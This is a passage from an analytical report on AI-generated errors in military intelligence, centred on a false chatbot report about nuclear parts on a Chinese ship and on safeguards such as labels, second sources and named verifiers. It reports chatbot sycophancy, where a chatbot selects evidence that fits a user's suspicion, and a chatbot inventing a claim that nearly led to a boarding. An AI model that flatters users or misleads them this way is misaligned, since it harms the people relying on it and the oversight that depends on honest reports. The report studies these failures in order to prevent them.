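Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a situation closer to hers. The two Wharton researchers gave 1,372 people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot before answering. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time.

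In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, while those who had one solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Those with a chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of its answers were false. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

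The experiments in this study showed that people accepted wrong answers from the AI. Defense One overstates this finding when it reports that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The difference matters a great deal for assigning blame, because an analyst who passes on a claim she knows to be false is lying, while one who has surrendered in this sense sincerely believes it.

The puzzles resemble the ship case in that a check was possible. Anyone could have worked out the price of the ball in a minute or so, but most people who had asked the chatbot did not. The 80 percent figure does not show how often analysts miss hallucinations, though, because the participants were not analysts, no lives were at stake, and the researchers had picked wrong answers that people find tempting even without a chatbot.

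Rewards and feedback helped people catch errors. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. So people can check more carefully when they have a reason to, which counts against the excuse that automation bias is irresistible. But these participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and few intelligence offices could reproduce the conditions they worked under. An analyst may wait months to learn whether a claim about a cargo was true, or never find out.

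More accurate models may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model is wrong 5 percent of the time and its users catch half of the errors. They are then misled by 2.5 percent of its answers. Suppose a better model is wrong only 1 percent of the time, but its users have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of the errors. They are then misled by 0.9 percent of its answers. Users of the better model are misled less often, but they are much less likely to notice any particular error.

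Commanders' orders can also weaken checking. When personnel trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standard procedures, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to senior decisions rather than to the operator's bias.

### When a chatbot agrees too readily

A report can mislead even if every fact in it is true. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so an analyst who already suspects something may receive mostly evidence that fits her suspicion.

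*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how a chatbot can mislead even a perfectly logical person by choosing examples because they fit the person's idea. Such a person follows Bayes' rule, under which evidence raises the probability of an idea if that evidence is more likely when the idea is true than when it is false. The chatbot would produce these examples whether or not the idea was true, so they are not evidence for it. But a person who doesn't know how the chatbot chose them will still count each one as support.

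Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a cargo is for weapons, or odds of 1 to 4. The chatbot shows her three documents, and she judges each to be three times as likely to turn up if the cargo is for weapons as if it is not. She multiplies her odds by three for each document, which brings them to 27 to 4, or about 87 percent. But if the chatbot searched only for documents that fitted her suspicion, and would have found three for almost any cargo, her estimate should stay at about 20 percent.

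The Princeton researchers tested the idea on 557 people with GPT-5.1. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another set of numbers. Only 5.9 percent of those who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule. When the chatbot drew its examples from a list of random even numbers, regardless of the participant's guess, 29.5 percent found it. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as versions the researchers had told to be agreeable.

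In one version, the researchers instructed the chatbot to give examples that fitted both the participant's guess and the real rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10 and 12. That example is accurate, but only 8.4 percent of this group found the rule. An intelligence reviewer who opened every source in a report would miss an error like this, because every source would support what the report said. To catch it, she would have to look for evidence the chatbot left out.

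A leading question may have helped produce the nuclear claim, but the analyst's wording is not public. Asking the same chatbot whether it was sure would have been a weak check.

### Less time and fewer people

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, the deadline cut the share of right answers from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, the share of right answers when it was wrong fell from 20.4 to 12.1 percent. But participants accepted its wrong answers about as often with the deadline (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent). The deadline hurt them mainly because they had less time to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

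War planners are under much more pressure than that. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, says AI systems now recommend targets faster, in some ways, than "the speed of thought". He told Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, that up to six months could pass between collecting intelligence and bombing the target in the Second World War and Vietnam. Jones also believes AI multiplies error "by orders of magnitude", but he gives no measurement. Faster work can produce many more errors in total without making any single decision worse.

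Speed also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army unit using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had relied on more than 2,000. Most of them were probably not checking intelligence, but some would have seen the same building or ship in another file. A former senior military official told Defense One that the pressure grows as a war continues, because after about two weeks forces are running through their prepared list of targets and start demanding new ones.

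Jack Shanahan, a retired general, holds commanders responsible. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times after the Minab strike that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said in the interview that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts. A commander with no targeting specialists can still refuse to strike, but the shortage weakens Shanahan's first point a little, because the leaders who let the specialists go have made verification harder for every commander.

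Time pressure is a better excuse in the Minab case, where planners had a long list of targets, than in the ship case. A merchant ship is slow and hard to hide, so the staff planning to board it probably had hours to check one claim.

### What a polished format does to trust

Participants in the aircraft experiments were sometimes told that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and sometimes that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with the tested adviser, compared with 4.6 percent with the one still being tested. The label made no significant difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a strength, since it usually makes sense to trust something more when it has passed more tests.

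The standard format of an intelligence report works like that label, and in the ship case a chatbot supplied the format. A well-trained officer might be more likely to be misled by it than a civilian who had never seen an intelligence report, because only the officer knows what the format is supposed to mean.

Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". An LLM writes up a hasty guess in the same smooth prose as a month's research. In a report written by a person, a commander's intelligence officer might have recognised the style of a colleague who tended to exaggerate, or noticed from clumsy wording that the author was unsure.

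Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident answers make people less vigilant, but they didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones. Researchers could easily test the effect of format by giving officers the same false claim as a pasted chatbot answer and as a finished report, and counting how many asked for the source in each case.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can catch most of the errors the first one misses, if the two work independently. Suppose an intelligence organisation issues 5,000 reports a month and 1 percent of them, or 50, have an invented central claim. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of these misses 5. If a second reviewer, who doesn't rely on the first, catches 90 percent of those, an average of 0.5 false reports a month remain, or one every two months.

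But the second reviewer may see that a colleague has approved the report and give it only a quick look. If she catches 20 percent of the remaining errors, 4 false reports still go out each month. The organisation has doubled its reviewing staff to stop one more false report a month. Each of those 4 reports also carries two approvals, and a commander may trust it more because of that.

Even the first reviewer's 90 percent catch rate may be optimistic. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers about 20 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 42 percent of the time with pay and immediate feedback. Working alone, that reviewer would miss 40 of the 50 false reports at the first rate and 29 at the second.

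A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors is doing the job well and will still approve about 60 false reports a year. An inquiry into any one of them would find a person who had missed something, and might stop there. But superiors decide how many reviewers there are, how independent they are and how much time they have. If opening the sources takes half an hour per report, reviewing all 5,000 once would take 2,500 hours a month, or roughly 16 full-time staff. That is expensive but feasible, and checking only the few reports that might send troops somewhere would cost far less.

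### How likely an alarming claim is to be true

An officer without access to the intercepts could still ask how probable the nuclear claim was in the first place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and that a tool correctly flags 95 percent of those ships and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Only about 1 in 100 flagged ships would be carrying such parts, though most people would call that a good tool and might assume that a flagged ship is almost certainly carrying them.

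Out of a million ships, 100 carry nuclear parts, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 innocent ships, which is 9,999. The probability that a flagged ship really carries nuclear parts is therefore:

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

The probability that a flagged ship is guilty is less than 1 percent. The tool is rarely wrong about any one ship, but innocent ships are so common that its false alarms far outnumber its correct detections. If a second tool of the same quality, using entirely separate evidence, also flagged the ship, the probability would rise to about 47 percent.

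The analyst may have asked about the Chinese ship because other intelligence, or the earlier seizure of Chinese-made components, had already raised suspicion. If 1 in 100 ships under similar suspicion carried nuclear parts, a single flag would raise the probability that this one did to about 49 percent. That might justify following the ship, but it would hardly justify boarding it.

A careful commander could therefore have seen that the nuclear claim needed separate evidence, even without reading the intercepts or knowing that a chatbot was involved. But the commander could not have calculated how likely the claim was to be false. That would have required the tool's rate of false alarms on real intelligence, which only the people who supplied the tool to analysts could have had measured.

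## How such incidents are reported, and whether blame hides them

The Pentagon could not measure how often chatbots mislead its analysts without a record of the errors that people had caught. The ship report belongs in such a record, but the public knows about it only because several people talked to CNN. It is unclear whether analysts in other units ever received a warning.

### From the cancelled boarding to the senators' letter

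The military called off the boarding in the spring and CNN published its story on 18 September, so the silence lasted at least about three months. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Some secrecy was reasonable, because the false report drew on intercepts and an announcement during a war might have helped China work out what the United States could intercept. That was a reason to withhold the information from the public, but not from other analysts with security clearances who were using similar tools.

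Three senior Democratic senators called for an investigation almost at once, in a letter to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons lead their party on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee, respectively. *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (Kalaycı, 2026) reported their call on 19 September, and Reed's office issued a news release two days later, according to Targeted News Service.

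IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the letter at length. The senators wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship report and the Minab strike. They also asked the inspectors to find out whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, and to publish more of their findings. The request about undisclosed failures may be the most useful, because CNN's sources had mentioned similar errors without giving details.

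The letter is more reliable as a list of questions than as an account of what happened. It refers to an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data in Minab, but the reported findings do not show that software chose the school. It also refers to public reports that such platforms have "repeatedly generated spurious outputs", a claim that goes further than the public evidence.

The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No realistic review could achieve that. The target may also be unhelpful, because an analyst whose superiors expect no errors has a good reason to keep quiet about her own.

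By early December 2026, eleven weeks after the letter, no public reply from Hegseth or Clayton had appeared, and no IG had publicly announced an investigation, though one may have begun in secret. An earlier request got a much faster response. In March 2025 Hegseth had discussed strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, that accidentally included a journalist. On 27 March, Shane (2025, *Senators request inquiry into military secrets shared on Signal app*) reported that the leaders of the armed services committee wanted an inquiry. The Pentagon's IG announced one within a week (Shane, 2025, *Watchdog to investigate Hegseth's sharing of airstrike info on Signal*). The IG's public report found that Hegseth had endangered troops (Roll Call, 2025, *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth's Signal use endangered troops*).

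Both the committee's Republican chair and Reed made the Signal request, and the journalist had already published much of the evidence. Only members of the minority party sent the 2026 letter, they cannot issue subpoenas on their own, and nearly all the evidence about the ship is secret. Either difference could explain the slower response.

Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump in late October, mainly about his own reported use of the chatbot Grok. They cited the ship and Minab as further examples of misuse (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They asked about past incidents involving chatbots and requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. There is no public sign that the briefing took place.

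They also asked how the White House preserves what people type into AI systems and the answers they get. The same question matters for the analyst's exchange with the chatbot in the ship case. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI use and results as records when they rely on them for decisions or official business. Each agency judges when that applies. It surely applies to an answer that led to aircraft taking off, but the analyst's unit may not have thought so the day the analyst asked.

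### Where an analyst could report an error

An analyst who discovers that her report is false would normally ask her office to correct or withdraw it. If the office refuses, or if the problem goes beyond one report, she can report it through several other official channels.

| Channel | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Correction or recall | The issuing office tells recipients that the report has changed or that they should stop using it |
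| Chain of command and intelligence oversight officials | Under Pentagon Directive 5148.13, staff report intelligence activities that may break the law, a presidential directive or Pentagon policy, and activities that could damage foreign relations |
| Inspector general | The IG reports especially serious problems to the head of the department, who must send the report to Congress within seven days |
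| Whistleblower complaint about an "urgent concern" | The IG has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the department then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees |
| Notification of Congress | Agencies keep the intelligence committees informed of their activities, including any "significant intelligence failure" |

A correction helps only if it reaches everyone who has used the report. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons laboratories was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his earlier reporting. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the defector's claims at the United Nations in February 2003. A presidential commission later criticised the failure. A chatbot's false claim could survive a correction in the same way if another unit had already copied it into its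 own report.

The ship report may have met the Pentagon's test for oversight reporting on two grounds. It probably broke the presidential ban then in force if it carried no warning that AI had written it. A boarding could also have badly damaged relations with China. But someone in the chain would have had to see the incident as an oversight matter. Officials who saw it only as a bad report caught in time might have corrected it without reporting it.

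A whistleblower complaint suits a pattern of errors better than a single honest mistake. The law defines an urgent concern as a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation or deficiency in an intelligence activity. One hallucination might not qualify, but an office's routine practice of issuing chatbot answers without checking them might. The deadlines also don't always prevent delay. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president for weeks, after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern.

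The duty to tell Congress leaves the executive branch to decide which failures are significant. The senators' letter cites news reports about the ship, but they may still have been briefed, since they could not have quoted a secret briefing in a public letter. A briefing can also omit a crucial fact. In his office's *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump's Boat Strike Campaign*, Senator Jack Reed complains that the Pentagon denied his committee basic information about strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. He says it failed to mention, in several briefings over months, that two people had survived the first strike.

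People considering a complaint to a military watchdog may also worry about what will happen to them. When Pete Hegseth announced his 2025 overhaul of the military's watchdogs in a speech to generals and admirals, he promised that there would be "no more anonymous complaints". House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* cites that speech and a Reuters report about concern over the overhaul. The Pentagon's inspector general must still by law protect the identity of employees who complain, with narrow exceptions, but an analyst deciding whether to call may be more likely to remember Hegseth's promise than this protection.

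None of these protections covers giving classified information to a reporter, which can be a crime. If CNN's sources did that, they made the near miss public through the channel that was riskiest for them.

None of the official channels requires anyone to count errors involving AI. Ten offices could each withdraw a report because of the same fault in the same chatbot, and no official might see all ten cases. Congress could require a count by law. Coons and Reed introduced a bill on the Pentagon's use of AI in June 2026, before the ship story broke (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026), and the requirement would fit in a bill of that kind.

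### Deterrence and concealment

People who favour punishment argue that analysts will check more carefully if they expect to suffer for a false report. A 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives this some support. Students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and those who had been told they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of automation bias. However, they expected only an interview with a researcher, which is much milder than a reprimand.

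Punishment also shows the victims of an error that the military takes the harm seriously. If an inquiry promised everyone immunity, a family in Minab might reasonably see it as a cover-up.

Opponents of punishment answer that people who expect it hide their mistakes, so the organisation can't correct the cause. A 1996 study of drug errors in hospitals by Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found that units with better leadership and working relationships recorded higher error rates. She attributed this to nurses there being more willing to report mistakes. If she is right, a command that counts its AI errors honestly may look more careless than one that hides them, and a general who ranks commands by those counts will penalise the honest one.

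More direct evidence comes from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 that required air traffic controllers to report incidents but protected those who did so from punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an aviation safety guide, reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the law's first year. Greater carelessness is very unlikely to explain such a large increase. Some of it probably came from the new duty to report, though, since controllers could be punished for staying silent.

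The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured in intelligence work. Suppose analysts in an open command, who do not fear punishment, make 100 serious errors a year and report 60. In a strict command, fear makes analysts more careful, so they make only 80 errors, but they report only 10. If each report leads to improvements that prevent half an error the next year, on average, the open command falls to 70 errors and the strict one to 75. If each report prevents only a fifth of an error, the strict command does better, with 78 errors to the open command's 88. Protecting people who report errors therefore does little good if their superiors do nothing with the reports.

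Hegseth himself has made part of the case against blame. In the same speech to generals and admirals, he said that honest mistakes should not define a career, because otherwise people would only try to avoid mistakes. He was talking about leaders who take risks, but the argument applies equally to an analyst who admits that she trusted a chatbot.

Most safety specialists favour a "just culture", a compromise in which organisations discipline people for recklessness and concealment but not for honest errors. A poorly trained analyst who trusted the chatbot would be protected if she reported the mistake. She would face discipline if she deleted the chat or described the claim as verified when she knew it was not. The difficulty is deciding who judges whether an error was honest. If the analyst's own commander does so, and the commander set the deadline that led to the error, she has little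 reason to trust the promise of protection.

Not punishing people does not guarantee openness, because embarrassment and secrecy can keep an error hidden just as well as fear of punishment can. Nobody is publicly known to have faced consequences for the ship report, and the military still has not published an explanation.

### What aviation learned from a near miss

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

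The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots did not want to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers and others send in reports, and NASA removes the names before adding the reports to a database. The FAA will normally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has not broken the agency's rules in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

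People have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA has issued thousands of alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings. The number of reports is good evidence that people will admit mistakes to a neutral body, but much weaker evidence of how many lives the system has saved, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. NASA warns that the number also does not show how often a problem occurs, since reporting is voluntary.

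An intelligence equivalent of NASA's incident reporting system for pilots would have trouble protecting people's identities. Thousands of pilots might have misread a particular chart, but only a few analysts could have written a report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship. Anyone with access to that report could identify its author, even if NASA or a similar body with security clearances had removed the name from the account of the incident. The system could still warn other users by publishing only the general pattern, for example that a chatbot had misidentified cargo after combining intercepts with public sources.

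### Separate inquiries after military accidents

The US armed forces separate safety investigations of aircraft crashes from legal ones. Safety investigators look for the cause so that similar crashes can be prevented. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use statements given under that promise to discipline anyone. Legal investigators gather their own evidence, which commanders can use for discipline and which can support claims for compensation. A pilot who tells safety investigators that he skipped a checklist could therefore still be punished if legal investigators find independent proof.

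The Supreme Court protected this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984). An Air Force pilot who was injured ejecting from his aircraft sued the company that made the seat. The company asked for confidential statements from the safety investigation, and the Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them.

Such inquiries may help prevent accidents, but accident figures can't prove it. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 39 in 1996, but safer aircraft carriers, standard procedures and less flying account for some of the fall. Accidents have also remained common despite the inquiries. A commission set up by Congress counted 198 deaths in military aviation accidents between 2013 and 2018.

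The Pentagon's accident rules, Instruction 6055.07, as worded, come close to covering the ship report. They describe a near miss as an unwanted event that would have caused injury, damage or another loss if circumstances had been slightly different. If officials had looked at the intelligence a few hours later, someone might well have been hurt. But the rules deal with accidents, and the boarding would have been deliberate. The error was in the reason for sending the aircraft and boats, which would themselves have worked properly.

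Safety offices also employ people who understand engines, weather and crew fatigue, and many of them would not have clearance to read the intercepts. If a helicopter on its way to the boarding had nearly hit the sea, the ship report would probably have qualified for a safety inquiry, but the inquiry would have concentrated on the flight. Without such a near miss, an officer could argue that the definition fits, but a safety office would probably pass the matter to the intelligence staff. People died in Minab, but the missile appears to have hit the building the planners had chosen, so the strike fits the military's procedures for investigating civilian deaths better than its accident rules.

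The Pentagon could extend the same separation to intelligence errors without treating them as accidents. In the ship case, the analyst could then have told a confidential inquiry what the training had left out and how often colleagues did the same thing. To punish the analyst, a commander would have had to rely on other evidence, such as the chat records, which may have contained most of what was needed.

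### What public databases can and cannot count

Outsiders usually turn to public databases to learn how often AI errors happen. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles and uses AI to help sort the events they describe. The OECD calls an event an incident if AI contributed to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. The ship report is a hazard by that definition. The Minab strike is an incident only if AI contributed to it, which investigators have not publicly established.

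One entry in the monitor has a heading about an AI targeting error that killed civilians, but its explanation says that no harm occurred. The software may have combined articles about the ship with articles about Minab, since many mention both. Whether a researcher recorded deaths for this entry would depend on whether they used the heading or the explanation. Anyone using the monitor to count military errors should therefore read the articles behind each entry.

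The AI Incident Database, a separate non-profit project, relies more on human editors, who review events that the public submits. The editors should catch an entry that contradicts itself, but they also depend largely on published reports. Neither database could have learned about the ship from the press before 18 September 2026, and a similar error that nobody mentions to a reporter may never appear in either. A rise in military entries could therefore mean that the armed forces are making more mistakes with AI, or that more people are talking to journalists.

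## Safeguards against acting on invented intelligence

A military can change its procedures after a near miss even if it never publishes a count of its errors. In 1979 and 1980 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together to warn of missile attacks, sent false warnings of a Soviet attack. By spring 1981 it had changed how it tested software, laid out its messages and checked what it sent. Several of those changes would suit AI-written intelligence.

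### The false warnings at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a mass missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the popular explanation, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion because the attack data came from simulation software. Either way, invented data had entered the live system and looked real. Officers had some reason to doubt it because the radar sites detected no missiles. A review board that worked much like an aircraft accident board then spent four months looking for the cause, according to a NORAD report published by the Archive.

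At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find it, and the crews started their engines again.

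The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled outgoing messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages laid out like a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some zeros into twos.

Officers concluded within minutes that the June warnings were false because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The ship report's claim, by contrast, was coherent, and presumably everyone received the same version, so readers could have exposed it only by comparing it with the original evidence.

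Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war, because senior leaders would have had to take many more steps first. But the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis.

### What NORAD changed

NORAD stopped using the attack layout for its test messages. It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and a display that let its staff see what they were sending, which they could not do before. Its commander began to release every outgoing warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings, under most conditions, with data straight from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. The military also built a separate $16 million site for testing software, so that test data could not reach the live system again.

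Leaders could have acted sooner. GAO had told the Air Force about serious problems with NORAD's computers, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of these alarms. The changes did not end false warnings. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, notes that false events were still occurring. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown had told President Jimmy Carter to expect false warnings, which he thought virtually inevitable. Brown relied on "human safeguards" to contain them.

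The table lists the main safeguards proposed for AI-written reports. The times are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Extra time | Who answers if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A note of what AI wrote | Under a minute per report | The analyst |
| Source links | A pointer from each claim to the passage that supports it | Minutes with good software, an hour or more by hand | The analyst, and the company if its software makes false links |
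| Saved prompts and outputs | A record of the exchange with the chatbot | Almost none if software keeps it | The officials who run the system |
| Second source | Separate evidence for the claim | Hours or days | The commander who acts without it |
| Named verifier | A person who opens the evidence and signs | Half an hour to several hours | The verifier, or the leaders who did not appoint one |
| Stricter checks for higher stakes | More checking before more serious actions | None for routine reports, hours for a boarding | The leaders who set the thresholds |
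| Training | Practice in spotting a model's errors | Several hours a year | The unit's commander |
| Testing before deployment | A measured error rate on realistic material | Weeks before release | The officials who approve the tool |

### Labels on AI-written passages

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), already requires any document or image made with the help of AI to "clearly state" this. If the product carries a high risk, the directive also recommends that the person responsible for a decision based on it be able to find out how the ministry developed, used and checked the AI.

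The directive does not cover common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, if the material they produce carries little risk. But an analyst may not know how others will use a report. The police officer in Birmingham probably also thought of Copilot as an ordinary office tool before a football match it had invented became evidence for banning supporters.

UK Ministry of Defence officials followed their own rule by noting in the directive that AI helped people produce only the cover page and foreword. The note is honest, but it doesn't identify which sentences in the foreword came from the AI. Readers will probably stop noticing such a label if nearly every report carries one. A label on the particular claim would be more useful, such as "A chatbot inferred what the cargo is, and nobody has checked the intercepts."

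There is some evidence that officers respond to labels. In the aircraft experiment, West Point cadets changed their answers about half as often when they believed their adviser was still being tested. A label might have led the staff planning the boarding to ask for the evidence before any aircraft took off, though it would not have stopped the chatbot from inventing nuclear components.

### Source links and saved prompts

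Directive 206 already calls for numbered source notes in many American intelligence reports. Software could also link each sentence to the passage that supports it. Readers who opened the link could check the sentence faster, though the link would not prove that the sentence is true.

In the ship case, a link would have worked best against an invented claim, because the analyst would have found no passage to link to. If the chatbot had misread a technical term, the link would have led to the right passage, but someone would have had to know the term to notice the mistake. A false claim copied from a website would have passed this check.

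NORAD's software could automatically compare outgoing messages with incoming data because both consisted of numbers, but checking whether a translated intercept supports a sentence in a report takes judgment. A second AI model could flag sentences that seem unsupported, but it would miss some and wrongly flag others, so an analyst would still have to read the source passages behind the most serious claims.

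Saved prompts mainly help investigators afterwards, but a reviewer who read them before the ship report was released could also have noticed a question that assumed the answer and stopped the report.

Records also show how often a fault occurs. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no record of false data from its own equipment before June 1980. Its spokesmen thought the equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody could check. Storing chatbot exchanges costs little, though exchanges about secret intercepts need the same protection as the intercepts.

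### A second source that does not depend on the first

NORAD's satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, while its radars tracked the missile itself. A similar heat source on the ground could cause a false alarm from the satellites, but was unlikely to cause one from the radars as well. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. They brought in more senior people only four times, though two of those four alarms came from NORAD's own computers.

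The British directive similarly recommends that people who use AI for advice know what other sources are available and where those sources come from, so that they can judge how much the AI is influencing their decision.

For the Chinese ship, a second source might have been a photograph of the loading, a port record or an intercept that the chatbot had not used. It could not have been another unit's report that repeated the chatbot's claim, or a second chatbot that read the same documents, because both chatbots could make the same mistake. If commanders had needed independent evidence for a boarding, the operation would probably have stopped at the planning stage.

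Requiring two sources is also the safeguard most likely to block a true report. Suppose half of all real shipments of nuclear parts leave evidence in only one place. A strict two-source rule would let that half through. A commander can miss fewer shipments by following a suspicious ship while analysts look for more evidence, because merchant ships are slow, but a missile crew with five minutes to decide can't wait for a second source.

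### A named person who signs for verification

After the false alarms, NORAD's commander had to release each outgoing warning, so everyone knew whom to ask about it. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires its organisations to identify who is responsible for each part of an AI system's development and use, and who is ultimately accountable for its use. Each major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. However, these officers oversee AI across a whole organisation and would not normally read an individual report about a ship.

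An intelligence report needs a signature from someone who has checked it against the original evidence. The signed statement should describe that check, because "reviewed" could mean only that a colleague corrected the spelling. It is much harder to sign a statement such as "I opened the intercepts and found the statement about the cargo in them" without having done so. The verifier must also have clearance to read the originals and enough time to do so, or the signature will only establish who takes the blame if the report is false.

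Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond. The same separation makes sense for a boarding. Whoever verifies the report should come from outside the planning staff, because a planner who has spent the night arranging aircraft and boats has a reason to hope the report is true.

A verifier like this would probably have stopped the ship report before its release, or at least before the aircraft took off. Officials eventually made the same check and found that the report was false.

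### Stricter checks as the stakes rise

Nobody can check every report this thoroughly. JSP 936 deals with this by requiring more senior approval for riskier uses of AI. An organisation can itself approve uses with minor or moderate ethical risks. Major risks need ministry-level oversight, for example from the ministry's investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers.

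Officials base the rating on the risk that would remain if all the precautions worked as intended. An official who assumes that analysts will check every answer could therefore give a chatbot a low rating, although experiments suggest that many users do not check. The scheme also rates each use of AI rather than each report, so a chatbot approved for summarising shipping news could still produce a claim that leads to a ship being boarded.

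It would be safer to let the planned action determine how strictly a report is checked. A unit could watch a ship on the basis of an unverified report, read the report's sources before following the ship, and require a named verifier and independent evidence before boarding it. The planners would have to start the check, so the analyst would not need to guess what others might do with the report.

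This would also take fairly little staff time. In the earlier example of an organisation that issues 5,000 reports a month, checking all of them took about 16 full-time staff. If 1 percent of the reports could lead to the use of force and each of those took four hours to check, that would be 200 hours a month, or a little more than one full-time post.

Strict checks can lead a unit to dismiss a real warning. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion in the command posts even after officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy might also exploit the delay caused by a slow check. Strategic Air Command responded by taking reversible steps, such as starting engines, before it was certain. For a boarding, the check has to be complete before troops reach the ship, and preferably before aircraft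 take off, since the Pacific airborne command post took off in 1980 even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

### Training and testing

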